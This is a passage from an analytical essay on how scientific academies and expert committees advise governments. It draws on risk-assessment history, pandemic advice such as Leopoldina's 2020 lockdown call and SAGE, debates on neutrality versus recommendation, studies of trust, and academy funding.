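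The diagram's outer zone is also very large, because a high value on either axis is enough to place a problem there. A tornado warning has very high stakes, for example, but nobody suggests that the townspeople should review the forecast. Funtowicz and Ravetz partly avoid this problem by linking high stakes to conflicting purposes, but then the vertical axis measures disagreement as much as danger.

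Their article is still the most cited in the journal *Futures*, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Post-Normal Science*. But Ravetz himself wrote in *Post-Normal Science and the complexity of transitions towards sustainability* (2006) that the theory was "approaching obsolescence" and needed renewal. He called the extended peer community an essentially political idea and thought its legitimacy still had to be established.

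### From separation to deliberation in the United States

Academies had meanwhile begun to change their minds. After disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, Congress asked whether the government should separate the scientific study of such hazards from decisions about regulating them. The US academies answered with the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which officials came to call the Red Book.

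The committee defined risk assessment as the use of facts to establish how exposure to a hazard affects health. It defined risk management as weighing the possible responses, including their social, economic and political aspects, and choosing one. An assessment could have four steps: establishing whether a chemical causes a particular harm, how the harm varies with the dose, how much of the chemical people encounter, and what risk results.

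The Red Book committee wanted agencies to keep a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessing risks and deciding how to manage them, but it opposed moving assessment to a separate organisation because it saw no clear benefit and expected slower and less useful reports. It also accepted that assessors make policy choices, for example when they choose a model for small doses, and asked them to explain these choices in writing. The committee had therefore already conceded part of the argument from inductive risk.

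According to Brown and Goble's *The Role of Scientists in Risk Assessment* (1990), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) built much of its regulatory work on the Red Book's model, and the Red Book helped restore public confidence in the agency after the troubled early Reagan years. Critics complained that assessment and management do not happen in an orderly sequence, and that the model could lead scientists to study the wrong problems. Defenders, including some who had helped write the Red Book, answered that nobody had proposed separating assessment and management completely.

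Brown and Goble support the distinction, but one of their cases shows how hard it is to maintain. In 1980 the EPA published a detailed assessment of the pesticide ethylene dibromide. It covered residues in food, the air workers breathed and contact with milling machinery, but not groundwater. In 1983 officials found alarming concentrations of the pesticide in the groundwater of four states, and by February 1984 the agency had cancelled all its major uses.

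Brown and Goble can only guess at the reasons for the omission. Monitoring data were lacking, and the assessors' disciplines may have narrowed their view. The contamination came from treating soil, the pesticide's largest agricultural use, and the difficulty of stopping that use abruptly probably mattered too. If so, a concern about management influenced which risks the scientists assessed. People with wells beside treated fields would have had good reason to ask about the water.

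In 1996 another committee went much further in the National Academies' *Understanding Risk*. It was originally asked to improve how agencies translate risk assessments for nonspecialists. It concluded that translation was the wrong goal, and called the older view of it, as a summary added at the end, "seriously deficient". It said agencies had to get the science right and also get "the right science", meaning studies of the questions on which a decision depends.

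Three disputes had persuaded them. In 1994 the EPA finished a $6 million reassessment of dioxin, which drew on research costing an estimated $1 billion. Scientists still disagreed, and a better estimate of the cancer risk would have answered only some of the questions that people near a proposed incinerator had. In Nevada, the government spent heavily on studying whether a nuclear waste store under Yucca Mountain might leak, while many Nevadans were asking why a state with no nuclear power plants, which already had the national nuclear test site, should take the waste at all. In East Liverpool, Ohio, test burns at a hazardous waste incinerator only increased the controversy. Some residents suspected that by the time of the tests the owners would have invested so much that the government could not refuse permission, whatever the results.

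The National Academies committee recommended that experts, officials and the people with an interest in the outcome deliberate together at every step. It put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to restrict participation, but it allowed representatives to stand in for large groups and agencies to use a simple standard procedure for routine approvals. The committee also insisted on protecting the analysis itself from political pressure. It therefore kept the Red Book's concern for scientific integrity but dropped the idea that scientists could define the problem by themselves.

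The three disputes show that more analysis may not settle a disagreement about something else, but they do not show that deliberation would have settled it. The committee admitted that nobody had carefully evaluated many of its examples of participation, and that there was no clear definition of success.

### The Royal Society's divided study

The Royal Society, Britain's academy, set out on a similar course but could not reach agreement. In 1983 it published a report on how to estimate technological risks on a common basis. John Ashworth, a former chief scientist in the Cabinet Office, recalls that the report rapidly became the standard British handbook. But social scientists and the public doubted that its methods could fully explain how people perceive and manage risk. When the society decided in 1991 to update the report, it brought in social scientists. It hoped for a statement as coherent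 as the first but could not produce one.

The resulting book, the Royal Society's *Risk Analysis, Perception and Management* (1992), contradicts itself. According to the Times Higher Education's *Why talk of risk is full of hazards*, engineers, statisticians and natural scientists wrote the first four chapters. They distinguished objective risk from perceived risk, regarded the public's perception as flawed, and called for more research and better statistics. The social scientists began the fifth chapter by saying that this distinction was "no longer a mainstream position". Christopher Hood and David Jones, two social scientists who contributed to the concluding chapters, summed up the book as "four chapters good, two chapters bad". The book now carries a notice that it is not a Royal Society report and that the views are the authors' own.

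An invented example shows what divided them. Suppose one technology kills ten people a year in scattered accidents, while another kills 10,000 once in a thousand years by destroying a town. An engineer who counts deaths will rate the two as equal, because both average ten a year. Residents who fear the second more may have misunderstood the numbers, but they may also think that losing a whole community is worse than losing as many people separately. Better statistics, the remedy in the first four chapters, would help with a misunderstanding but not with a difference in values.

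Gottstein thought academies' greatest strength was that they could combine many disciplines. But when the Royal Society added disciplines, it could no longer agree on a common answer, which suggests that the 1983 agreement had depended partly on who was absent. The society later tried again on a smaller scale, when the head of Britain's Food Standards Agency asked it to design a way for scientists and social scientists to assess risk together. They began with a rule that kept older cattle out of the food supply because of BSE (mad cow disease).

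By 2019 Europe's academies had adopted a middle position. SAPEA's *Making sense of science for policy under conditions of complexity and uncertainty* (2019) found that politicians most need scientific help when the science is complex and incomplete and people interpret the issue differently. It regarded rigorous method as the best test of scientific quality, but added that decision-makers also need other knowledge, including local experience that only people who live with a problem can supply. It therefore preferred the term "evidence-informed" to "evidence-based".

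The group's chairman, Ortwin Renn, wrote in the preface that research cannot establish conclusively which model of advice works best, because people disagree about what counts as success. Neither supporters of academies nor supporters of deliberation can therefore show that their preferred model produces better decisions.

### Whether a list of options can be neutral

An academy might solve the problem of framing by describing every reasonable course of action. In an essay in Wilsdon and Doubleday's *Future Directions for Scientific Advice in Europe* (2015), the philosopher Martin Kowarsch and the economist Ottmar Edenhofer compare experts to cartographers. They propose that experts map policy pathways and the trade-offs between them, while politicians choose the route. The map should include each pathway's side effects and the values it depends on, because a government may give up a goal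 once it sees what the means would do.

The philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown replied in 2017 that choosing which pathways to map is already a value judgement. They also reject the broader hope that scientists can leave all such decisions to politicians. Bschir and Lohse share this concern and, in *On Elephants and Octopuses* (2025), quote Havstad and Brown's view that scientific work involves "a complex series of judgments whose complete deferral is unattainable". Because many of these judgements are highly technical, Havstad and Brown think removing experts from them would be undesirable as well as impractical.

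In Roussos's table of flood defences for London, for example, every option is a barrier. A planner might have added the option of moving homes away from the river, and an insurer the option of accepting some floods and compensating the victims. Even if every entry in the table were correct, a minister who relied on it would still choose a barrier.

Adding options helps, but the combinations soon become too numerous to report, as with the technical choices in Betz's proposal, and somebody must choose the few worth describing. How the options are grouped also matters, since one proposal to move homes will look eccentric beside five designs for a barrier.

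Havstad and Brown are right that no list of options is free of value judgements. A list might still be neutral between the parties to a dispute if each party can add the option it prefers and the committee examines every option equally thoroughly. This is a modest standard, but an academy can meet it, and outsiders can check whether it has. It protects only people who have someone to speak for them, and future generations, for example, cannot propose options themselves.

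### Alternatives to a single committee

Some critics would change the structure of expert advice instead of bringing in the public. The philosopher Stephen John starts from a 2021 case in which Britain's vaccine advisory committee recommended against vaccinating adolescents for Covid-19. Its members considered only direct medical benefits, not the benefits of less infection in society and less time in isolation. Ministers did not follow the advice, and John thinks they were justified because they weighed those other benefits differently.

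John concludes that governments should consult several separate panels, which he compares to the blind men in the fable who each feel a different part of an elephant. One panel might advise from a medical perspective and another from an educational one, and each could make recommendations. Politicians would then decide which perspective should count most.

Bschir and Lohse argue that separate expert panels on a pandemic may not be describing the same problem, since doctors may see a health crisis where sociologists see something else. They compare the problem to an octopus, which changes shape according to its surroundings. They want the different experts on one panel, where members can expose assumptions that their colleagues take for granted. The panel would offer a few scenarios instead of trying to agree on one recommendation. One scenario might put individual health first, and another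 might give more weight to the harm done by a long lockdown.

The joint panel would make it harder for a minister to choose the most convenient experts and would spare him contradictory reports. But its members would again filter the options in private, which critics of the ordinary committee dislike. Separate panels have an advantage when one group sees an extreme danger, because its warning reaches the minister before colleagues from other fields have softened it. Bschir and Lohse concede that their own model is demanding and needs a lot of resources.

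Another proposal is that scientists should base unavoidable value judgements on values that the public has endorsed. Kurtulmuş (2026), in *Science-Based Policymaking*, supports this aim but shows that scientists cannot achieve it by each applying those values separately. Suppose the citizens of a coastal city want to be moderately cautious about rising seas. Climate scientists estimate a 15 per cent probability of damage, and economists estimate the damage at $125 million. To be cautious, each group raises its estimate by 20 per cent, so they report 18 per cent and $150 million. The city multiplies the reported figures and expects a loss of $27 million, when the central estimates would have given $18.75 million. The result is 44 per cent too high because the two increases multiply (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44).

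Somebody therefore has to check for caution when an advisory body combines the evidence. The example also counts against John's separate panels, since a minister who knows that economists care about money would not discover the error. A simple remedy is for each group to report its unadjusted central estimate and range, and for the city to add caution once, at the end.

It is harder to know what the public's values are. Kurtulmuş warns that advisers and politicians may both have reasons to shape the evidence to make an unpopular policy look acceptable. Where citizens are divided, estimates based on the majority's values would be democratic but not neutral, because the minority would receive figures already biased against its values. Carrier's separate packages of advice avoid this problem, since each side can find one based on its own aims.

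The oldest of these alternatives is the science court, which the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz first proposed in the 1960s. Scientists on opposite sides of a dispute would present their evidence and cross-examine each other before a panel of scientist judges from neighbouring fields. The judges would rule only on the facts and publish their findings, and elected politicians would make the decision. Federal officials in Washington took an interest in the idea in the 1970s, but it never became an established institution.

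Like neutral advice, the science court separates facts from policy, but it relies on open conflict, whereas academies rely on consensus. Cross-examination would probably have exposed the gap in the assessment of ethylene dibromide if one side had had an interest in groundwater. Weinberg thought such procedures suited trans-scientific questions, where they could force experts to admit the limits of their knowledge. For strictly scientific questions he trusted experiment and criticism by other specialists, because a hearing run by lawyers tests a witness's honesty rather than his competence. Kantrowitz's scientist judges would reduce that difficulty, but their verdict could give a false impression of certainty, and they would have little to settle if nobody knew the answer.

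### Competence, speed and capture

Defenders of expert committees reply first that many disputes are scientific. Weinberg's example was a reactor's emergency cooling system. Small experiments had raised doubts about it that specialists could resolve with further tests and analysis, but he feared that public pressure would force a decision before they had finished. Public meetings cannot replace those tests, so there is good reason to let engineers estimate the chance of failure. There is much less reason to let them decide alone whether the inquiry should also cover evacuation routes or the cost of closing the plant.

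Time is a more serious problem for post-normal science, because Funtowicz and Ravetz recommend the slowest kind of inquiry for decisions they describe as urgent. In an epidemic, the harm may be done before a representative group has agreed on the question. As a partial solution, the National Academies suggest deliberating in advance about the methods that agencies will then use routinely. Before an emergency, a government could ask citizens which losses they most want to avoid and how much disruption they would accept, then give their answers to its advisers when the emergency comes. The method would fail if the danger were of a kind that nobody had discussed.

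Defenders also expect organised interests to dominate any open process. Funtowicz and Ravetz accept lawyers and pressure groups as members of the extended peer community, and a company can send staff to every meeting, which a farmer cannot do during harvest. Weinberg reports a similar complaint about hearings on nuclear licences, where the public's representatives usually knew less than the applicant's. The National Academies' answer is to pay for the travel, time and technical help of people who could not otherwise take part. Even then, participants may speak mainly for one place. If Nevadans can reject nuclear waste, it stays near reactors in other states, whose residents also have a stake.

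Expert committees are open to capture too. During the BSE crisis, the European Union relied on a Scientific Veterinary Committee that included many British scientists and officials. According to *Structuring the Interface between Scientific Expertise and Political Decisions*, a European Parliament inquiry found that the committee tended to reflect the thinking of the British agriculture ministry. In 1997 the EU responded by tightening its rules for choosing scientific advisers and requiring them to declare possible conflicts of interest and record minority views in published minutes. These reforms made the experts more independent and their disagreements easier to see, but officials and scientists still chose the questions.

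## Whether advisers should recommend and warn or only set out options

Another complaint about neutral advice is that it can fail to convey urgency, and involving more people would not fix that. Suppose engineers find muddy water seeping out at the foot of the dam, a sign that it may be eroding from within. They send the minister four options, from doing nothing to emptying the reservoir, and describe the costs and risks of each in the same tone. Every line may be accurate, but a busy minister could take it for an ordinary decision and leave it until next week.

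Critics of restraint say that a bare list of options can hide an emergency. They add that advisers who hold back still affect what happens, because officials and the public tend to take silence as reassurance.

Reassuring the public about a risk can be disastrous. *The power and pitfalls of science advice* (Cartlidge, 2014) recalls the 2009 earthquake in the Italian town of L'Aquila, which killed more than 300 people. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over claims that they had falsely reassured residents, though an appeal court later cleared the scientists. The earth scientist Thomas Jordan, who led an international review of earthquake forecasting after the disaster, thinks an amateur's baseless alarms had trapped the experts into playing down the risk. He wants to separate advisers cleanly from decision-makers. Pielke disagrees because he thinks the purpose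 of advice is to bring expertise into the decision.

Advisers can also suffer for speaking out. In 2010 Australia's chief scientist, Penny Sackett, said publicly that the country was not acting fast enough against global warming, just after the government had shelved its emissions trading scheme. She resigned within nine months, halfway through her term. She gave personal and professional reasons, and nobody has shown that her statement was the cause.

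A defender of options advice can reply that the engineers wrote a bad list of options. A good one would open with the danger and include a deadline: "Unless the water level falls by Thursday, we put the chance of failure this month at one in three." Gottstein would have approved, since he thought academies had a duty to raise the alarm. The remaining dispute is whether the engineers may add, "So empty the reservoir." If everyone puts the lives downstream first, the recommendation adds little to the warning and may save time, but it adds much more when people disagree about what they are willing to lose.

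### Pamuk's paradox

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk thinks that better drafting cannot remove the problem. In *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* (2021), she argues that people expect a scientific committee to be both neutral and useful, and that it can become more of one only by becoming less of the other. By neutrality she means refraining from moral and political judgements, so that the advice serves people with different values equally well. By usefulness she means helping a democratic government to set its goals and reach them. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

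1. Governments want advice in order to act, so whether advice is good depends partly on what they are trying to achieve.
2. Advisers must decide how much evidence is enough, which words to use, what to leave out and which models to report.
3. They can do this well only if they consider the goals and values of the people they advise.
4. If they do, they give up some of the neutrality on which their authority rests. If they refuse, their advice is less useful.

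Conclusion: advisers can be blamed whatever they do, for activism or for unhelpfulness, and sometimes for both at once.

The decision about evidence is the problem of inductive risk again, but choosing words and summarizing also involve value judgments. A committee that calls a change "damage" or "harm" is judging it to be bad as well as describing it. The committee could avoid such words by reporting only how acid rain has altered the chemistry of a lake, but most readers would then not know whether to worry. Anyone who shortens a long report must also decide what matters in it.

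Pamuk also argues that the best-supported findings are not always the most useful. A minister may need a disease model that covers hospital beds over the next month, even if another model predicts something less relevant more accurately. A cautious minister will also want to hear about unlikely disasters. Suppose a committee is confident that an epidemic has a 90 per cent chance of killing 5,000 people, and has weak evidence for a 2 per cent chance that it will kill 500,000. The likely outcome adds 4,500 expected deaths (0.90 × 5,000) and the unlikely one adds 10,000 (0.02 × 500,000). If the committee leaves out the unlikely outcome because the evidence is weak, it omits more than half of the expected deaths.

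Pamuk makes this point against Betz's advice to say only what is beyond reasonable doubt. The warning about how committees behave is fair, but Betz's "frank scientist" would still mention the disaster as a possibility.

### What the pandemic cases show

Pamuk contrasts a failure to warn with a false alarm. Early in 2020, modellers advising the British government predicted between 250,000 and 500,000 deaths from Covid-19. The main advisory committee, SAGE, did not recommend strict measures until late March. Members later said in interviews that they had not seriously considered a lockdown, partly because they thought it politically unacceptable.

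In 1976, after swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey, a committee advising the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) at first recommended producing a vaccine but not yet using it. The agency's director wanted to vaccinate everyone, so he telephoned the members to ask whether they would object, and none did. Some 40 million Americans received the vaccine, at a cost of $135 million. The feared pandemic never came, and doctors linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disease. Several committee members later admitted that they had thought a pandemic unlikely.

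The British case is a problem for Pamuk's argument. The advisers left out lockdown because they had made a political judgement about what the public and ministers would accept. Listing it beside the other options, with the likely deaths under each, would have made their advice more neutral and more useful.

Her example about masks is similar. In February and March 2020, American health officials did not know whether masks would slow the spread of the virus, and they feared that a rush to buy them would leave hospitals short. They told the public that masks did not work. Anthony Fauci, a leading government scientist, said there was "absolutely no reason whatsoever to wear a mask". When officials reversed the advice in April, many people ignored them. Officials could have explained the uncertainty and the risk of a shortage, which would have given people more information without concealing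 any judgement.

The paradox fits a third case better. The CDC's vaccine committee had to say who should receive scarce Covid-19 vaccines first. It initially proposed putting all essential workers ahead of older people, because more of the workers belonged to minorities the pandemic had hit hardest. The committee called the resulting difference in deaths "minimal", but the CDC's own data implied thousands of extra deaths. After public criticism, the committee moved people over 75 up the list. States needed a ranking quickly, and no ranking could be neutral between fairness to minorities and saving the most lives.

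Neutrality and usefulness conflict less often than Pamuk suggests, because an adviser can give conditional advice for each of several sets of values. The conflict becomes serious when there is room or time for only one answer, which is common in an emergency.

### Publishing the losing argument

Pamuk considers two ways a committee might make value judgements properly, and rejects both. Scientists could follow their own conscience or their idea of what the public wants, but where society is divided they have no good way to discover the right answer. A government could instead choose a committee that represents society, but it would be too small, and its organisers could not choose the right perspectives without already knowing what is at stake, which the committee exists to find out.

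She therefore wants advisers to start a public debate rather than settle one. Committees would vote where they could not agree, and the minority would publish a dissenting opinion, as US Supreme Court justices do. The opinion would explain which rejected alternative the minority preferred and why. Discussions would stay private, and only the disagreements that remained at the end would become public.

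A published dissent goes further than a note that members disagreed, because it gives the losing side room for a complete argument. It would probably have helped in 1976, when doubts inside the committee never reached the president. It would have helped less with SAGE, since a committee cannot record a dissent about an option that nobody seriously considered. The challenge to SAGE came from outside, when a group of prominent scientists set up Independent SAGE, streamed some of its meetings and published all its advice. Pamuk credits the group with pushing the official committee to release its evidence more readily. Opposition parties also used the group's reports against the government. That was legitimate, but it would make it harder for an academy in the same position to look neutral.

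One objection is that ministers would choose the dissent they liked. Pamuk answers that people who trust scientists to produce the right consensus, but expect politicians to abuse anything less, are assuming the best of one group and the worst of the other. Another objection is delay. She replies that scientists rely most on poor evidence in emergencies, so their advice needs more scrutiny then. That is true, but a minister may still have to act before the scrutiny is finished.

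The effect on trust is harder to judge. Pamuk cites experiments in which people did not lose trust in findings when scientists reported uncertainty, especially when they gave it as a number. But disagreement between experts is different from a range around an estimate, and Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication*, found that it had negative effects on audiences more often than numerical uncertainty did. Pamuk knew of no expert committee that had published written dissents during the pandemic, and she accepts that nobody can be sure of the consequences of publishing them without trying it.

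### The German academy's call for a lockdown

In the 1980s the Max Planck Society could say that advising the government was a job for a national academy, which West Germany lacked. Germany gave that role to the Leopoldina in 2008. On 8 December 2020, after a partial lockdown had failed to control Covid-19, the academy published *Coronavirus pandemic* (2020), its seventh short statement on the subject that year.

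Leopoldina gave its recommendation in the opening paragraph: "from a scientific perspective it is essential to impose a strict lockdown". The German original, *Coronavirus-Pandemie* (2020), uses "unbedingt notwendig" ("absolutely necessary") for "essential". The academy recommended that from 14 December pupils should not have to attend school and people should work from home where possible. It also recommended that from 24 December until at least 10 January all shops except those selling essentials should close, and the government should ban tourist travel and large gatherings.

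The statement is seven pages long, and almost two of them list the 34 members of the working group and the staff. The group included virologists, doctors, economists, psychologists, a theologian and a lawyer. They cited a public database of infections and two modelling papers that members of the group had helped write. They estimated that the spring lockdown had cut contacts by 63 per cent, against about 43 per cent for the partial lockdown. They also compared three policies. Under strict measures, new infections would fall below 50 per million inhabitants by January. If the government kept the existing rules, or tightened them slightly, infections would stay level or drop a little.

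The authors admitted that restrictions caused serious social, economic and psychological harm. They argued that a short, strict lockdown would cost the economy less than months of partial closure, but gave no figures for either.

The next day Chancellor Angela Merkel used the statement in parliament to justify a hard lockdown. On 13 December the federal and state governments agreed to close most shops from the 16th, eight days earlier than Leopoldina had proposed. Politicians still made the decision themselves, but the academy had made a hard lockdown much easier to defend than the other options.

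### Esfeld's protest and the academy's reply

Michael Esfeld, a philosopher of science at the University of Lausanne and a member of Leopoldina since 2010, protested to the academy and then in public. In *Wissenschaft und Aufklärung in der Corona-Krise*, Esfeld (2020) calls the claim of scientific necessity a blatant misuse of science by scientists. In an English article for the American think tank AIER, he complained that the academy had presented one position as the scientific view although scientists disagreed, had moved directly from facts to a demand for coercion, and had used its reputation to support the government during a public controversy.

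The second complaint is the strongest. No model of infections can show that shops must close, because that also depends on how much freedom and income people should give up to prevent deaths. The academy could have avoided this problem by putting its own figures in a conditional sentence, which would have been just as urgent and almost as short: "If the aim is to bring infections below 50 per million by January, only the strictest of these three policies is likely to achieve it."

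Esfeld's own case against lockdowns is much weaker. He cited a review in which the typical death rate among infected people was 0.27 per cent and concluded that the virus did not endanger the population as a whole. If 60 per cent of Germany's 83 million people had caught it, about 134,000 would have died at that rate, and Germany's population is older than most. He also claimed that in every scenario lockdowns take away many times more years of life than they save. For Germany he relied on an economist's study of the spring lockdown, which converted lost economic growth into lost years of life because the economy and life expectancy have grown together in the past. That link does not show that a few weeks of closure shorten lives by the same proportion, and an uncontrolled epidemic also harms the economy. By December, vaccination was also about to start, so people who avoided infection that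 winter might never face the virus unprotected.

Critics who did not share this objection to lockdowns reached a similar conclusion about the academy's reasoning. Wiesing, Becker and colleagues (2021), in *Wissenschaftliche (Politik-)Beratung in Zeiten von Corona*, reviewed all seven statements from 2020. They accept that Leopoldina was right to advise under great time pressure, but find that it mostly made demands when it should have set out options or said which goal each recommendation served. They also quote the historian Caspar Hirschi, who compared the tone of the December statement to that of a manifesto.

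Wiesing and colleagues distinguish the authority of knowledge from the authority of a person. A virologist has the authority of knowledge on transmission, but on school policy has only the authority of an experienced and sensible person. Advice that rests on personal authority may come from scientists, but it is not scientific advice. The academy's name hid this difference, especially since its board had not formally adopted the working group's text, as it usually does. The group also included the head of the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, which belongs to the health ministry. So one of the ministry's most senior officials had helped write independent advice addressed mainly to his own ministry.

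The values behind the Leopoldina's coronavirus statements were stated only later. According to EASAC's *Leopoldina Ad Hoc Statements on the Coronavirus Pandemic*, the statements follow the principle that protecting everyone's life and health is the "non-negotiable basis" of all measures. Stating this principle was an improvement, but hardly any society accepts it without limit. Wiesing and colleagues point out that a society that did would have to ban alcohol and tobacco and severely restrict road traffic.

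In its February 2021 newsletter, the academy defended its approach in general terms, without naming Esfeld. Leopoldina (2021) explained that its ordinary reports take months or years, while these statements took weeks or less and therefore had no long lists of sources. They were consensus papers that offered options and recommendations, and elected politicians made the decisions. Individual scientists were free to disagree in their own names.

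Working quickly is a good excuse for a short bibliography, but not for leaving out the goal behind the advice, which the authors could have stated in one sentence. Knowing that members may dissent elsewhere also doesn't help a minister if the official paper mentions no disagreement.

Leopoldina continued to issue warnings. Its tenth statement, *Coronavirus-Pandemie* (November 2021), called for "clear and consistent measures – immediately!" and expressed concern that some politicians and members of the public had not grasped how serious the situation was. This time, the authors presented the need for immediate action as their individual and joint view, to the best of their knowledge. This wording is more honest than "from a scientific perspective" and no less alarming. Leopoldina later joined in the Vienna Theses, which hold that science should inform politics but not legitimise it, according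 to the summary in Research Professional News' *Top scientists clarify how knowledge should inform policies*.

### The Royal Society and the climate sceptics

Leopoldina told a government what to do, whereas the Royal Society, in its quarrel with Exxon Mobil, was mainly defending scientific findings. In September 2006 Bob Ward, a manager at the society, wrote to the company's British arm to complain that Exxon Mobil had given $2.9 million in the previous year to 39 American groups that misrepresented climate science. He asked which groups in Britain and the rest of Europe it was funding and reminded the company that it had promised to stop funding such groups.

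Correcting a false statement about the climate is compatible with neutral advice, because accurate facts help anyone deciding on climate policy, whatever their aims. But Ward was also asking a company to stop funding its political allies, which is closer to campaigning. The society could have published a correction of the groups' claims and left journalists and shareholders to pursue the funding. Its impatience is understandable, though, because a correction does little if a wealthy company keeps paying for the same errors to be repeated.

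A later dispute came from inside the society. In 2007 it had published *Climate Change Controversies*, a public guide to misleading arguments and the scientific answers to them. In the introduction, the society described people who seek to "distort and undermine" the science and deny how serious the consequences could be. In 2010, 43 of its well over 1,000 fellows complained that its public statements made the science sound too certain, and the society agreed to review them.

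The replacement, *Climate Change: A Summary of the Science*, came out that September. It sorted the science under three headings instead of answering opponents: points of wide agreement, points with wide consensus but continuing debate, and points that are not well understood. The last group included changes in regional climate and how quickly melting ice sheets would raise sea level. The society kept its main conclusion that there was strong evidence that human activity had caused most of the warming of the previous half-century.

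Some sceptics welcomed the revision as a retreat, which shows that even a careful change of tone can have political effects. But the new guide was more useful to a government, since a minister planning sea walls needs to know that the ice sheets are a major uncertainty. The fellows who complained were a small minority, and some were sceptical of climate policy. The society was still right to act on their complaint, because it could make the guide more precise without weakening any conclusion the evidence supported.

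### Whether taking sides costs trust

Advisers who favour restraint often say that an academy loses public trust when it recommends a policy. Several research groups have tested versions of this claim, mostly by studying trust in individual scientists rather than in academies.

Kotcher and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, showed 1,235 American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of his Facebook posts, chosen at random from six. The posts ranged from a report of a recent finding, through a general call for action, to support for a specific policy. Readers found the scientist about equally credible after five of the six posts, including one that supported limiting carbon emissions from power plants. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants. None of the posts detectably changed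 trust in climate scientists in general.

This is good evidence against the claim that any recommendation destroys credibility. It also suggests that the particular policy matters, though two policies are too few to explain why. A single post from a stranger is also weak evidence of what happens when a well-known body takes sides for years.

In *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) tested the effects of the scientific journal Nature's endorsement of Joe Biden for president in October 2020. The following summer, Zhang told some of the 4,260 Americans in the study about the endorsement and gave the others an unrelated message about the journal's new design. Among Donald Trump's supporters, news of the endorsement greatly reduced trust in Nature and lowered trust in scientists in general. It also cut by more than a third the share who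 asked to see the journal's articles on Covid-19 vaccines when offered them. Biden's supporters gained little or no trust, and the endorsement hardly changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

The requests for articles make this result more convincing than a change in survey answers alone would be, because people passed up information that might have protected their health. But endorsing a candidate is much more partisan than recommending a lockdown or a carbon tax. The study therefore gives academies a strong reason to stay out of elections and a weaker one to avoid recommending policies.

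In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) tested milder political signals by showing about 1,700 Americans profiles of scientists whose Twitter posts were neutral or leaned towards one party to different degrees. The more strongly a scientist's posts favoured either party, the less credible people found the scientist and the less willing they were to read their work. Partisanship therefore seems to reduce scientists' credibility and readership even when they don't endorse a candidate.

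Scientists could also state their values openly, as many critics of the value-free ideal recommend. *Values in Environmental Research* (Elliott et al., 2017) reports two online experiments about a fictional scientist who studied bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. In one he assessed the evidence, and in the other he recommended a policy. Acknowledging his values tended to make him less credible, but the effect depended on whether readers shared those values and whether his conclusion went against them, as it would if he valued economic growth but still found the chemical harmful.

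*Values Disclosures and Trust in Science* (Hicks and Lobato, 2022) partly repeated the earlier study with about 1,000 people and found no overall loss of trust from disclosure. Participants trusted a scientist who valued public health more than one who valued economic growth, even when they themselves put growth first. Both studies used the same chemical and an invented scientist, so they show at most that disclosure does not reliably reduce trust. An academy that discloses an unpopular value may be trusted less than one that discloses a popular value, which unfortunately gives academies a reason to disclose selectively.

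*Trust in Scientists and Their Role in Society Across 68 Countries* (Cologna and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people, whose average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some 83 per cent thought that scientists should communicate with the public, 52 per cent that they should be more involved in making policy, and about half that they should actively advocate specific policies. These answers make it hard to argue that the public as a whole wants scientists to stay silent. But people who welcome advocacy in a survey may be imagining advocacy that they agree with, and the link between political views and trust differed from country to country.

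For academies, the evidence is indirect. An academy's credibility may be better protected than a lone scientist's, because readers know that many experts checked its report. But it may also have more to lose, since distrust could spread to all its members and later reports, even on subjects where nobody doubts its competence. Surveys taken around real events can't easily provide direct evidence. In the survey that Wiesing and colleagues cite, German trust in science was lower in November 2020 than in April, but Leopoldina had not yet called for the strict lockdown.

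An average can also hide the loss of trust that matters most to an adviser. Suppose an academy's recommendation raises trust by 2 points on a 100-point scale among 70 per cent of citizens and lowers it by 5 points among the other 30 per cent. Average trust falls by only 0.1 points (0.70 × 2 − 0.30 × 5 = −0.1). But if the 30 per cent include most supporters of the party that wins the next election, ministers may no longer want the academy's advice.

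## Whether money and members' opinions bias academies

A minister may stop trusting an academy, even one that makes no recommendations, if he suspects that donors or the members' politics shaped its findings. Such suspicions date back at least to 1975, when the journalist Philip Boffey published *The Brain Bank of America*. The book, a study backed by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, concluded that the US academy was often too close to the government agencies and industries with a stake in its advice.

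Ties of this kind are fairly easy to find, but showing that one changed the advice is much harder, because nobody can see what the same committee would have written without it.

### Government money

In April, the House Science Committee (2026) told the president of the US academies that around 85 per cent of their funding came from government. Its letter cited the treasurer's report for 2024 but did not show the calculation. The National Academy of Sciences' *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists $205.1 million in government grants. The share of income these grants make up depends on what we count as income.

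| Income counted | Total | Government share |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions and grants only | $277.3 million | 74% |
| All revenue except investment income | $291.5 million | 70% |
| All revenue | $361.7 million | 57% |

The middle figure is probably the fairest, because the academy made unusually large gains from selling investments that year. None of the three is close to 85 per cent. State government money doesn't seem to explain the difference either. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Report of the Treasurer* (2024), which covers 2023, all public sources together paid for less than 70 per cent of the academies' programme, and the federal share was in long-term decline.

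The total also shows little about who could put pressure on a particular study. Of the $200.6 million that federal agencies paid in 2023, the Department of Transportation provided $77.7 million and the Environmental Protection Agency only $2.4 million. The academies could easily survive losing the EPA's funding, but they would find it much harder to survive if a president made every agency withdraw its funding at once.

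Germany's Leopoldina depends on the state even more. The federal research ministry provides about 80 per cent of its core funding and the state of Saxony-Anhalt the other 20 per cent. But core funding is safer in one respect than the American system, in which agencies mostly pay for studies one at a time and can stop ordering them. Leopoldina's call for a lockdown in December 2020 helped the Chancellor, but that is little evidence that its funding biased its advice, since scientists in countries with quite different arrangements also recommended lockdowns.

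Federal cuts in 2025 showed how much the American academies depended on government money. Clare Zhang (2026), in *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding*, reports that they lost more than 50 federal contracts and cut their staff from 1,200 to 1,000. Their spending on federally sponsored work fell from $205 million to $189 million, though a spokesperson warned against treating this fall as a measure of cancelled awards, because many awards run for several years. President Trump and other Republicans have since proposed ending federal funding, alleging conflicts of interest on climate panels.

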